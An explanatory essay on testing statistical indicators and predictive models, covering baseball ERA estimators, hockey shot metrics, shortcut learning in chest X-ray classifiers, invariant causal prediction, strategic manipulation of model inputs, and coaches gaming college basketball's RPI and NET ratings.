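The constant C, usually about 3.2, puts FIP on the same scale as ERA. A pitcher with 20 home runs, 50 walks and 180 strikeouts in 180 innings has a FIP of 50/180 + 3.2, or about 3.5. The inputs come from McCracken's argument about what pitchers control. The weights roughly follow the runs each event adds. A home run adds about 1.4 runs and a walk about a third of a run, and multiplying by nine innings gives weights of about 13 and 3.

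In effect, FIP shrinks every pitcher's hit rate on balls in play all the way to the average, as if that rate had zero reliability. A variant called xFIP does the same to the share of fly balls that become home runs, which had a correlation of −0.03 between seasons in FanGraphs' data for 2002 to 2012.

FIP is more consistent from one season to the next than ERA. FanGraphs compared consecutive seasons by pitchers who threw at least 140 innings in each and stayed with the same team. The correlation was 0.62 for FIP and 0.41 for ERA from 1955 to 2012, and 0.58 and 0.37 from 2002 to 2012. Piette and colleagues also found that FIP contained the most signal of the 19 statistics they ranked for starting pitchers. For relief pitchers, who throw far fewer innings, it ranked 13th, behind ERA.

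Skill-interactive ERA (SIERA), which Matt Swartz and Eric Seidman introduced in 2010, takes its weights from a regression. They chose strikeout, walk and ground-ball rates as inputs because these tend to persist from season to season, then regressed the same season's ERA on the rates and on squares and products of them. In the resulting formula, an extra strikeout lowers the estimated ERA less for a pitcher who already has many.

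Swartz and Seidman did not choose SIERA's inputs purely by fit. They joke in Baseball Prospectus that a regression on "sock height" might predict ERA best and still mean nothing. They left out home runs, knowing that this would worsen the fit to the same season, and noted that adding the hit rate on balls in play would improve that fit further. In their test, SIERA's typical error was 0.96 runs for the same season, compared with 0.77 for FIP. For the following season it was 1.16, compared with 1.22 for FIP and 1.43 for ERA. SIERA had the smallest next-season error in all six pairs of seasons. A modeller choosing by same-season fit would have picked tRA, which had the smallest error, 0.76, but uses line-drive rate, which pitchers hardly repeat.

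The test makes ERA look like a worse predictor than it is, because it used last season's ERA without shrinking it toward the league average. With a correlation of around 0.4 between seasons, even the league average alone would predict a pitcher's next ERA better than his unadjusted ERA from last season.

Correlations don't have this problem, because shrinking every figure by the same proportion leaves them unchanged. FanGraphs' *ERA Estimators, Pt. I* gives correlations for 2017 to 2019.

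| Estimator | With the same season's ERA | With next season's ERA |
|---|---|---|
| FIP | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| xFIP | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| SIERA | 0.65 | 0.40 |

FIP fits the same season best and forecasts the next one worst, but the forecasts cover only 134 pairs of seasons, too few to distinguish 0.37 from 0.42. FIP is also only modestly better than ERA at forecasting. In FanGraphs' *The Best Predictors of Second-Half ERA*, second-half ERA had a correlation of 0.21 with first-half ERA and 0.25 with first-half FIP. In Pitcher List's *Going Deep*, ERA was slightly better, with 2017 ERA explaining 11.4% of the variance in 2018 ERA and 2017 FIP explaining 9.7%.

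A more repeatable statistic isn't necessarily much better at forecasting. Baseball Prospectus compared FIP with the 2016 version of its Deserved Run Average (DRA), using data since 2010. DRA's correlation with itself a year later was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for FIP. But its correlation with the next year's runs allowed was 0.33, compared with 0.31 for FIP. An analyst who only wants to forecast ERA can fit a model to next season's ERA. FanGraphs' *Tool* lists several estimators built this way, including pFIP, which changes the weights in FIP.

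### Repeatable for the wrong reason

A player's height barely changes from season to season and separates players very well, but it doesn't measure how well someone passes. Franks and colleagues give the more extreme example of the postal code of a player's birthplace, which would score perfectly on all three of their measures. They suggest relevance as a fourth test, which could be a statistic's relationship with winning. Reliability only limits how strongly a statistic can correlate with skill. If a statistic's reliability is 0.67, that correlation can be at most √0.67, or 0.82, and it can be zero.

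Recording errors can also repeat. WikiEducator recounts that in 2004 Alan Ryder published a model of shot quality in hockey, similar to expected goals in soccer, and called its results "very credible". In 2007 he issued what he called a product recall, because he had come to suspect that scorers in some rinks recorded shots as closer or farther than they really were. Distance was the model's most important input, and a bias in one rink does not average out over thousands of shots as random errors would.

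An analyst who tests only for repeatability can mistake this bias for skill. A team plays half its games in its home rink, so if the scorers there record every shot as too close, the team's shots will look dangerous in both odd-numbered and even-numbered games, and again the next season. A better check is to correlate a team's home figures with its away figures. The analyst can also check whether visiting teams seem to shoot from closer in one rink than they do everywhere else. If they do, the scorers are the most likely reason.

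Baseball has a similar problem with line drives, which scorers distinguish from fly balls by eye. Davies and Basco report that Colin Wyers found a modest correlation between the height of a stadium's press box and the rate of line drives recorded there. One data company responded by assigning its video scouts to parks at random, having at least two of them watch each ball, and timing how long the ball was in the air.

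### Goals and shots in hockey

Hockey analysts have largely moved from judging teams by goals to judging them by shots, because there are about ten shots for every goal. Over 20 games a team might take 600 shots and score 60 goals. If both vary randomly around their expected totals, luck typically changes the shots by about 4% and the goals by about 13%. Shots should therefore show sooner which team is better, provided the better team takes more of them.

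Rob Found argues that this move was a mistake, since only goals decide games. Found fitted 14 models to team results from 2005–06 to 2014–15, each using one statistic. Goal difference fitted best and shot difference came sixth. Found then tested these two models on the 2015–16 season, which was not used in the fitting. The goal model's predictions were significantly related to the teams' results (p < 0.005), but the shot model's were not (p = 0.077).

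As Found describes the test, the weights came from earlier seasons, but the goals and shots came from 2015–16, the season whose results the models had to predict, so it wasn't a forecast. Goals will nearly always do well on such a test because they determine who wins, just as ERA fits a pitcher's runs allowed better than FIP does. The case for shots is that they forecast later games better, and Found didn't test that. The gap is also less decisive than the p-values suggest, because they correspond to correlations of about 0.55 and 0.33, and with 30 teams a difference of that size could easily be luck.

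Found's comparison of players has the same weakness, because plus-minus counts many of the same goals that won the games. Teams that gave more ice time to forwards with a good plus-minus won more, while the equivalent measure for shots had no significant relationship with winning. For defenders, neither measure was significantly related to winning.

Found also reports that teams won 50.4% of the time when they outshot their opponents and 49.5% when they were outshot. This comparison probably understates the value of shots because it doesn't adjust for teams shooting more when they are behind.

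Found's strongest evidence comes from a test of repeatability. Some analysts treat the percentage of a team's shots that score, and the percentage of opponents' shots that its goaltender saves, as almost pure luck. In Found's data from ten seasons, teams differed significantly in both percentages, but not in the number of shots they took or allowed. This is good evidence that shooting and saving involve lasting differences in skill or in the quality of chances.

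Those differences are small in any one season. If each team had a constant true level over the decade, Found's figures would imply a reliability of about 0.12 for shooting percentage and 0.14 for save percentage. A forecaster should therefore shrink a team's unusually high percentage most of the way to the average. But a team's true level probably isn't constant, because squads change a lot in ten years. That turnover could also explain why the number of shots did not differ between teams over the decade, even if a team's shot count repeats well from month to month.

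A fairer test would use Macdonald's split to see whether goals or shots from the odd-numbered games better predict goals in the even-numbered ones. Found suggests that the best measure may combine goals and shots, and the same test could also estimate how much weight to give each.

### Testing the model and testing the indicator

A model of shot quality and a rating built from it need different tests. An analyst can test the model on held-out shots, because the records show which of them went in. They cannot test the rating this way, because no record shows how good a finisher each player is. Instead, they have to ask whether the rating is repeatable, distinguishes between players, adds anything to the goal tally, and makes sense to coaches. A rating that ranks players exactly as goals do adds nothing new, so a close match with an existing measure is not necessarily a good sign. A more accurate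 model can also produce a worse rating, for example when an expected-goals model learns which shots good finishers take.

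## Testing whether an input still works in new settings

In hockey, the recorded distance of a shot depended partly on who was keeping score at the rink. Medical images carry similar traces of the hospital that made them, and a model can use these traces to predict who is ill. Held-out images from the same hospitals contain the same traces, so testing on them does not expose the problem. Researchers call such a trace a shortcut. It predicts the target in the training data but is not the sign of illness the developers wanted the model to find, and the model fails where the trace changes or disappears.

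### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%) or a hospital network in Indiana (1.0%). Some of this gap may exist because Mount Sinai's labels counted cases that a radiologist had called only possible.

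A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both combined. But its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined figure is higher because most of the ill patients came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH. A model that ranked images only by source, with all of Mount Sinai's above all of the NIH's, would have had an AUC of 0.861.

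The network's inputs didn't include a hospital label, but the hospital was easy to identify from the image. A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Even without the token, most regions of an image were enough to identify it as the NIH's with at least 95% certainty.

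Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates had caused the high score. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
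| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better at the two training hospitals when the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia more strongly. In the samples where pneumonia rates differed most between those hospitals, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. The network's performance fell in Indiana, but this fall is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

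The problem can also occur within one hospital. A network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

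A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several research teams trained models on images of COVID patients from one source and images of other patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore separated the COVID patients from the others perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach with 408 COVID images from journal articles and websites and 112,120 other images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their performance on images from Valencia in Spain. Using simpler models did not improve the results, and neither did counting only the Valencia patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID.

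To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an image of a COVID patient and an image of someone without COVID. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID by about a million in the image of the person without it, and divided them by about 280 in the COVID patient's image. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds by more in the image of the person without COVID, and none lowered them as much in the COVID patient's image.

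Corrections for milder shortcuts do not work on data like these, co-author Joseph Janizek explains in an article from the University of Washington's computer science department, the Allen School (2021). A common correction trains the model to ignore the source of an image. If the source and the illness coincide perfectly, the model then has to ignore the illness too.

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed that networks could "predict" diet from knee X-rays. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, they had an AUC of 0.63 for eating refried beans and 0.73 for drinking beer. The same networks could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove the influence of the equipment and the clinic had little effect, because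 the networks picked up other patterns.

More recently, researchers have taken the existence of shortcuts as established and studied how they spread and where they are located inside a network. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that hospitals increasingly build on large pretrained models, so one shortcut can pass into many diagnostic tools. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that researchers have documented what these models do wrong but not the internal mechanism. Some groups are trying to remove shortcuts through training. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) penalises a network when its features for the illness share information with its features for known shortcuts, and reports that this reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once in three image datasets.

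### How to look for a shortcut

The most direct check is to hold out a whole hospital or a whole year instead of random cases, and to report the score for each hospital separately. A lower score at a new hospital doesn't prove that an input has failed, because the patients there may be harder to diagnose. A model trained at the new hospital provides a useful comparison. On Mount Sinai's images, the network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.695, while Mount Sinai's own network had 0.802. The images could therefore support better predictions, though the second network also benefited from learning Mount Sinai's style of labelling.

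Even an unsound model can score well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had never seen, so a model that relied on it could do well there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that detects the tube will score well at any hospital, but will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

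Hill's experiment suggests another check, called a negative control. The modeller looks for an effect where no genuine one can exist, so any success must have another cause. The modeller can change the target, as with the refried beans, or change the input, for example by blacking out the lungs and training the model on what is left.

A good control target is related to the suspected shortcut but not to anything the input could legitimately reveal. Beer drinking is an imperfect target, because a knee X-ray contains information about sex and body size, and men drink more beer on average. Some of the AUC of 0.73 may therefore reflect anatomy rather than differences between clinics.

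*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate COVID patients from others, that property is a shortcut in the dataset. The test found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists put together, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

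These tests show that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about information inside a network. A researcher may be able to identify the hospital from the numbers the network computes, even if its diagnosis does not depend on that information.

The modeller can test whether the model uses a cue by altering only that cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Their test needed the random patches as a control because any edit might disturb a network. Heatmaps of the pixels that most influence a prediction can suggest what to alter. *RoentMod* lists heatmaps, direct tests for shortcuts and edited images as the three main approaches.

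Removing the cue and retraining is less informative because the new model may use a substitute, as the networks in the knee study did. The same can happen when a leaked input is removed.

The modeller should also test the model within subgroups, such as patients from one ward or one type of scanner. A model that detects pneumonia should still be able to rank patients by risk when they were all scanned on the same type of machine, but a model that detects only the scanner type cannot. The modeller can run this check only on groups recorded in the data.

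A link with the scanner is sometimes worth keeping. Mount Sinai used portable scanners for patients who were too ill to travel to the X-ray department, so the type of scanner can help indicate how ill a patient was. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore differences between scanners can remove a shortcut, a useful signal, or both.

### Why causes should carry over

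Causal theory offers a way to predict which inputs will keep working before anyone has data from the new setting. Suppose that dust at work (X) damages the lungs (Y), and that damaged lungs cause coughing (Z):

Y = X + noise

Z = Y + noise

Both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. A new hospital might serve a dustier town or measure coughing differently. Neither difference changes how much damage a given amount of dust does, so a model that predicts damage from dust will have the same error as before. In general, if a new setting doesn't change the mechanism that produces the outcome, the outcome keeps the same distribution given all its direct causes.

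By contrast, the error of a model that uses coughing can grow without limit if the new hospital's measurements are different enough. Under the theory's assumptions, a model based on the direct causes therefore has the lowest possible worst-case error, though another model may have a lower error in a particular hospital.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* uses artificial data to show how large the advantage of leaving out an unreliable input can be. The shape of an object determines its label, and its colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% of the time in the test. An ordinary model was right about 99% of the time in training and 14% in the test, while a model that used only shape was right about 85% of the time in both. Few real changes are as extreme as this reversal.

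### Invariant causal prediction

Usually nobody knows for certain which inputs are causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the theory around and use differences between settings to find them. Their method has four steps:

1. List every possible set of inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the same regression holds in every setting, with the same weights and the same distribution of errors.
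3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the inputs that appear in all of those sets.

To apply this to the dust example, suppose that the variance of dust exposure is 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B, while everything else is the same. With unlimited data, the regressions would look like this:

| Inputs | Hospital A | Hospital B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error 2 | Error 5 | No |
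| Coughing | Weight 0.67, error 0.67 | Weight 0.83, error 0.83 | No |
| Dust | Weight 1, error 1 | Weight 1, error 1 | Yes |
| Dust and coughing | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Yes |

Dust is the only input in both sets that pass, so the method classifies dust as a cause. It leaves out coughing, even though adding coughing to the model with dust alone halves the error.

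The method also limits the chance of reporting a false cause. The true set of causes passes step 2 unless the test wrongly rejects it. If it passes, step 4 cannot report anything outside it. So if the test wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time, the chance of reporting any false cause is at most 5%.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions. The way the outcome arises from its causes must be the same in every setting, so the method could fail if one hospital diagnosed lung damage more readily than the other. The inputs must generally include all the direct causes, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the inputs and the outcome, although Peters and colleagues describe some exceptions. The outcome cannot be part of a feedback loop, and the regression must have the right form.

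The settings also have to differ enough. If dust exposure had the same variance at both hospitals, all four sets would pass, including the empty one, and the method would select no inputs. Small samples have a similar effect because the tests can't detect the differences. Testing every set is also difficult when there are many inputs, since 20 inputs form more than a million sets.

Peters and colleagues also apply the idea to experiments in which biologists switched off genes in yeast. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity. The second gene is therefore a possible cause, though it would still have to be in the intersection in step 4.

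### Testing the theory on real data

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether causes carry over better to new settings than other inputs do. They collected 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several settings. For each task, they used published research to pick one set of inputs that were almost certainly causes and a larger set that also included possible causes. They trained a range of models on each set and on all the inputs, and compared the models' accuracy in the settings they were trained on and in new ones.

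The diabetes task, for example, has 25 inputs and uses racial groups as the settings. Four inputs, including education and past smoking, counted as clear causes. The larger set had 17 inputs, including obesity and diet, which can affect diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis. Six inputs, such as high blood pressure, were probably consequences of diabetes.

Allowing for sampling error, models with all the inputs were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both old and new settings. They also tended to lose less accuracy in new settings than models with only the clear causes, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. The clear causes held up better only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the model using them just predicted the more common outcome.

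The smallest causal sets did not test the theory fairly, because it requires all the direct causes. In two tasks from intensive care, only five of 7,491 inputs counted as clear causes. The larger sets, which are a better test, lost about as much accuracy in new settings as the full set of inputs did in 15 of the 16 tasks, but they never did better overall.

To check whether misclassified inputs could explain the result, Nastl and Hardt added or removed single inputs and tested 500 random sets of inputs for each task. The only exception was a task about whether pupils would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in new settings. This doesn't support the causal theory, since the skill is clearly a cause. They also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned any causes for only one.

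*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) found something similar, although it was written to promote a causal model. The model using only direct causes did well on new data, but a version that could use all the inputs did better. The tests included training on patients admitted before 2014 and predicting outcomes for later ones.

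This is partly because other inputs can stand in for causes that nobody recorded. For example, a hospital can record a patient's cough even if it doesn't know how much dust the patient has breathed in.

Consequences can also be more reliable when combined with causes than on their own. In the dust example, coughing alone fails the invariance test, but dust and coughing together pass. Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern in the five tasks that included likely consequences. Adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new settings in all five, even though the consequences alone did extremely badly in two.

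Another explanation is that many new settings contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, the best prediction for each person is also the same everywhere. A modeller then does best by using all the inputs to estimate that chance as accurately as possible.

A cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt cite studies in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. A model that uses class size as an input could therefore fail in a new state, even though class size is a cause of teaching outcomes.

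Methods that train on data from several settings, to learn features that work in all of them, have had similar difficulties with images. One such method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training setting. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error. The comparison used seven collections of images, held out one setting at a time, and involved training 45,900 networks. With a modern network and standard variations of the training images, ordinary training matched or beat the special methods overall.

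The gains in earlier papers may have come partly from researchers tuning their methods on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also say how to tune it. One way to tune a method without using the test data is to leave out each training setting in turn and choose the version that does best on the settings left out.

### When knowing the causes helps

A modeller often has a few labelled cases from the new setting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when adding causal knowledge improves on using those cases alone. This depends on how much the candidate models differ in performance in the new setting, and on how many labelled cases are available to compare them.

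Their example has two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, each symptom equals the outcome plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new setting, both causes and one symptom rise by t, while the other symptom still equals the outcome plus noise. The table gives the squared error of models trained in the old setting.

| Inputs | Error | No change (t = 0) | Small change (t = 1) | Large change (t = 3) |
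|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four inputs | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The model with all four inputs is best when t is below about 1.22. Above that, it is best to leave out the symptom that changed but keep the stable one. The model with only the causes is never the best in this example, though it beats the model with all four inputs once t exceeds about 2.45.

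The first row shows how invariant causal prediction can go wrong. If only one of the two causes had varied between the old settings, the method would identify only that one. The result would be correct, but a model based on it would predict badly when the other cause changed.

Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing the better of two models takes on the order of 1/Δ new cases when their errors differ by Δ. With fewer, no method can reliably avoid an extra error of about Δ. In the example, the difference in error between the model with all four inputs and the model without the changed symptom is 0.83 when t is 3, but only 0.06 when t is 1. The smaller difference takes about 15 times as many cases to detect, but choosing the wrong model also adds much less error.

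Picking the model with the lowest error on the new cases can be less efficient. It may need a gap of order 1/√n to work, where n is the number of new cases, instead of 1/n. With 100 new cases, those gaps are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues' method trains a model on the old data for each candidate set of inputs. It uses half of the new cases to discard candidates that differ too much from a model trained on new cases alone. It then uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates, and repeatedly discards those far from the combination.

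With plenty of old data, the extra error of the result, compared with the best possible linear model in the new setting, is at most about

min(C × d/n, ε + Δ′)

where d is the number of inputs, C is a constant, ε is the extra error of the best candidate and Δ′ is the largest gap too small to detect. The first term is roughly what the modeller would get from the new cases alone, so trying the candidates does little harm. But the proof covers only linear regression, and it needs at least on the order of d log d new cases. For the intensive-care data with 7,491 inputs, that could mean tens of thousands of patients.

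These results are compatible with those of Nastl and Hardt, whose tasks mostly seem to involve mild changes in setting. High blood pressure is still associated with diabetes in another group of people, so a model that leaves out blood pressure loses accuracy. A metal token that marks Mount Sinai's patients doesn't help predict pneumonia in Indiana, and a modeller who knows this should remove it without waiting for new data.

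A modeller with an ordinary table of inputs and no cases from the new setting should usually keep every legitimate input if that setting is much like the old ones. If it may be very different, even a few dozen labelled cases from it can be enough to compare models with and without a doubtful input. Using only causes as inputs makes most sense when large changes are likely, nobody can say which inputs they will affect, and the important causes have been recorded. Even then, the way those causes produce the outcome has to stay the same, and it may change once people start acting on the model's predictions.

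## What happens when people act on the model

An input can predict an outcome well in every past setting and still fail once decisions depend on it, because people change their behaviour to suit the model. Suppose a lender finds that applicants with larger bank balances default less often, and starts to use the balance in its decisions. Some applicants will borrow from a relative for a week to raise their balance. They look safer but are no more likely to repay, so the balance now predicts default less well. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Tests on past data can't reveal the problem, because past applicants had no reason to alter their balances.

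### When people pay to alter their inputs

Hennessy and Goodhart calculate how large the resulting error should be. In their model, a modeller fits a regression to data from a time when nobody altered the inputs, and publishes it. Each later person can add some amount to an input, at a cost the modeller knows. They choose the amount that maximizes their predicted outcome minus the cost. The alteration changes the prediction but not the outcome.

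Take a single input with a coefficient of b, and suppose that adding a costs (c/2)a². The person then maximises

ba − (c/2)a²

A person does best by adding a = b/c to the input, which raises their prediction by b²/c and costs them b²/(2c). If b is 3 and c is 1.5, everyone adds 2 to the input at a cost of 3 each, and every prediction is 6 too high.

The modeller can correct this by subtracting 6 from every prediction, but people will still pay to alter their inputs. Anyone who didn't would get a prediction 6 too low, and avoiding that is worth spending 3. So everyone pays and gets the same prediction as if nobody had altered anything.

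The penalties that modellers use against overfitting also reduce this bias. With several inputs that are equally hard to alter, the bias is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by c. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, so a stronger penalty means less bias. Lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. That sum equals the bias when altering an input by up to one unit is almost effortless and going further is prohibitively hard, because everyone then alters every input by one unit.

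Dropping a redundant input can therefore make a model easier to manipulate. Suppose two inputs carry the same information and c is 1.5 for both. A model that uses one of them, with a coefficient of 3, has a bias of 6. A model that gives each a coefficient of 1.5 predicts equally well on clean data but has a bias of 3. Similarly, Hennessy and Goodhart show that averaging two models that share no inputs halves what people spend on manipulation, if they would spend the same amount manipulating either model alone.

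The cost of an alteration may also depend on its size relative to the true figure. A large company can hide an extra million in its accounts more easily than a small one. If the cost is ca²/(2x), where x is the true figure, each company inflates its figure by the same proportion, to x(1 + b/c). Subtracting a constant no longer works, so the modeller has to lower the coefficient. If the clean coefficient is 3 and c is again 1.5, the modeller should publish a coefficient of 1.5. Every company then doubles its figure, and 1.5 × 2x gives the original 3x.

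Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure that produces both corrections:

1. Pick a candidate set of coefficients.
2. For each case in the clean training data, work out how that person would alter their inputs if the model used those coefficients.
3. Calculate the prediction error using the altered inputs, and add any penalty.
4. Try other candidates, and keep the one with the lowest total.

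Step 2 is difficult because the modeller has to know what alterations cost, and people differ in how much they can alter their inputs. Suppose half of the people in the first example can't alter their input at all. The average bias is then 3, and subtracting it leaves the manipulators' predictions 3 too high and everyone else's 3 too low. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias completely.

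### Gaming and improvement

People sometimes respond to a model by changing the outcome as well as the inputs. A loan applicant who saves more each month has a larger balance and may also become more likely to repay. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define a scoring rule as encouraging improvement if the average outcome is better after people respond to it than before, and as encouraging gaming otherwise.

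Their example is a company that hires programmers partly on their contributions to open-source software, which anyone can help to write. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages applicants to improve. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the rule leads applicants to contribute more without becoming more skilled. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

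Miller and colleagues prove that any method guaranteed to find a rule that encourages improvement, whenever one exists, could also be used to discover causes. Suppose one of two variables, A and B, directly causes the other, but we don't know which. We use the method to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists and the method will find it. If B causes A, changing A has no effect on B, so the method will report that it found no rule. The result therefore shows which variable is the cause. The proof assumes that a cause can always be changed in some way that improves its effect on average.

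Past data alone usually can't show which of two linked variables causes the other, so a modeller who wants to encourage improvement needs causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment. Miller and colleagues argue that attempts to do without this knowledge are unlikely to succeed, but they don't claim it is impossible to get.

It would be natural to conclude that the model should use only causes as inputs, but a consequence can sometimes encourage improvement too. Suppose study increases knowledge, knowledge raises a test score, and a college rewards only the score. Let t be the extra study and s the rise in the score, and suppose the two together cost

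½(1.25t² − ts + s²)

Because of the middle term, people who study can raise their score with less effort. The best choice is s = 1.25 and t = 0.5, so knowledge rises by 0.5 even though the college never measures study. Without the middle term, people would raise only the score, perhaps by cheating. A college that wants its students to learn therefore has to know how much effort each way of raising the score takes, as well as what causes what. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) develops a learning algorithm for cases where only some of the inputs causally affect the outcome.

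### Ratings in college basketball

College basketball provides nearly four decades of experience with a rating that teams could influence. From 1981 to 2018, the committee that picks the field for the main American tournament relied heavily on the Ratings Percentage Index (RPI). *An easily implemented and accurate model for predicting NCAA tournament at-large bids* gives its formula:

RPI = 0.25 × own winning rate + 0.50 × opponents' winning rate + 0.25 × opponents' opponents' winning rate

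Three-quarters of a team's rating therefore depended on whom it played. Over a 30-game season, turning one loss into a win added about 0.008. Replacing an opponent that won 20% of its games with one that won 70% added the same amount through the middle term alone, whether the team won or lost. *Technical Overview of Safe3Step (S3S)* (2025) calculates that in college lacrosse, which also uses the RPI, Hampton would have risen from 76th to 38th if it had joined one of the strongest leagues and lost every game.

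Coaches learned to choose opponents with this in mind. Sports Illustrated's *Scheduleball* (2012) compared two rankings of teams' non-league schedules by difficulty over five seasons, one using the RPI's method and the other using opponents' efficiency, a better guide to their quality. Colorado State's 2011–12 schedule ranked 26th by the RPI but only 130th by efficiency. The team had scheduled opponents that would win many games in weak leagues. It had also hosted a lower-division team, a game the RPI ignored, instead of a very bad team from its own division. It finished fourth in its league and still got into the tournament comfortably.

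Pittsburgh's coach, Jamie Dixon, openly explained, "in scheduling, the NCAA is gonna look at RPI. So I care about RPI." The NCAA runs college sport and the tournament. In 2010 Pittsburgh's schedule ranked 158th for difficulty by efficiency and 49th by the RPI. The committee seeded the team third in its region, although its efficiency was more consistent with a seventh or eighth seed.

This is good evidence that coaches tried to raise the rating but weaker evidence of how often they succeeded. Sports Illustrated picked the largest gaps from five seasons of data, and with more than 300 teams a year, some large gaps will arise by luck. Only five borderline teams in that period had a gap of 100 places or more. A good team could also get a low RPI because of its schedule. In January 2017, Indiana ranked 135th by the RPI and 29th by KenPom, and Gasaway (2017), in *Beyond the RPI*, points out that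 anyone could have predicted the low RPI from Indiana's schedule before the season began.

The RPI also seems to have made some schedules harder. USA Today's *How Scheduling Has Evolved in the Era of RPI* (2013) reports that coaches had seen more and more teams earn places after playing difficult opponents. Georgetown, once known for easy early games, could no longer risk them. Fans may welcome better games, but by Miller and colleagues' definition, harder schedules count as improvement only if they make a team better.

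### From the RPI to NET

In 2018–19 the NCAA replaced the RPI in men's basketball with the NCAA Evaluation Tool (NET). NET counted a win by more than 10 points as a win by 10 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019), which should have removed the reason to run up the score against weak opponents. But NET also included uncapped net efficiency, the points a team scores per possession minus the points it allows per possession. In a game where each team has 70 possessions, a 10-point win gives a net efficiency of 0.14 and a 40-point win gives 0.57.

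Coaches noticed within months that the NCAA's new rating, NET, rewarded efficiency. Will Wade of Louisiana State said that his team wanted to "pour it on" to protect its efficiency figures, according to Sports Illustrated's *How Efficiency Margin Is Impacting Team Résumés Under the NCAA's NET Rankings* (2019). North Carolina State, which had easily beaten a string of very weak teams, ranked 26th by NET but would have ranked 112th by the older RPI. The gap shows that NET rewarded easy wins over weak teams, but not that North Carolina State had planned for it, since the NCAA announced NET only in the summer before the season.

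The NCAA dropped the capped margin and two versions of winning percentage after two seasons, as CBS Sports' *NCAA announces changes to 'simplify' formula for college basketball's NET ratings* reports. It kept a measure of results and an efficiency measure that now adjusts for opponent strength and location. This adjustment should reduce the benefit of scheduling weak teams, but teams still benefit from beating a given opponent by a wider margin.

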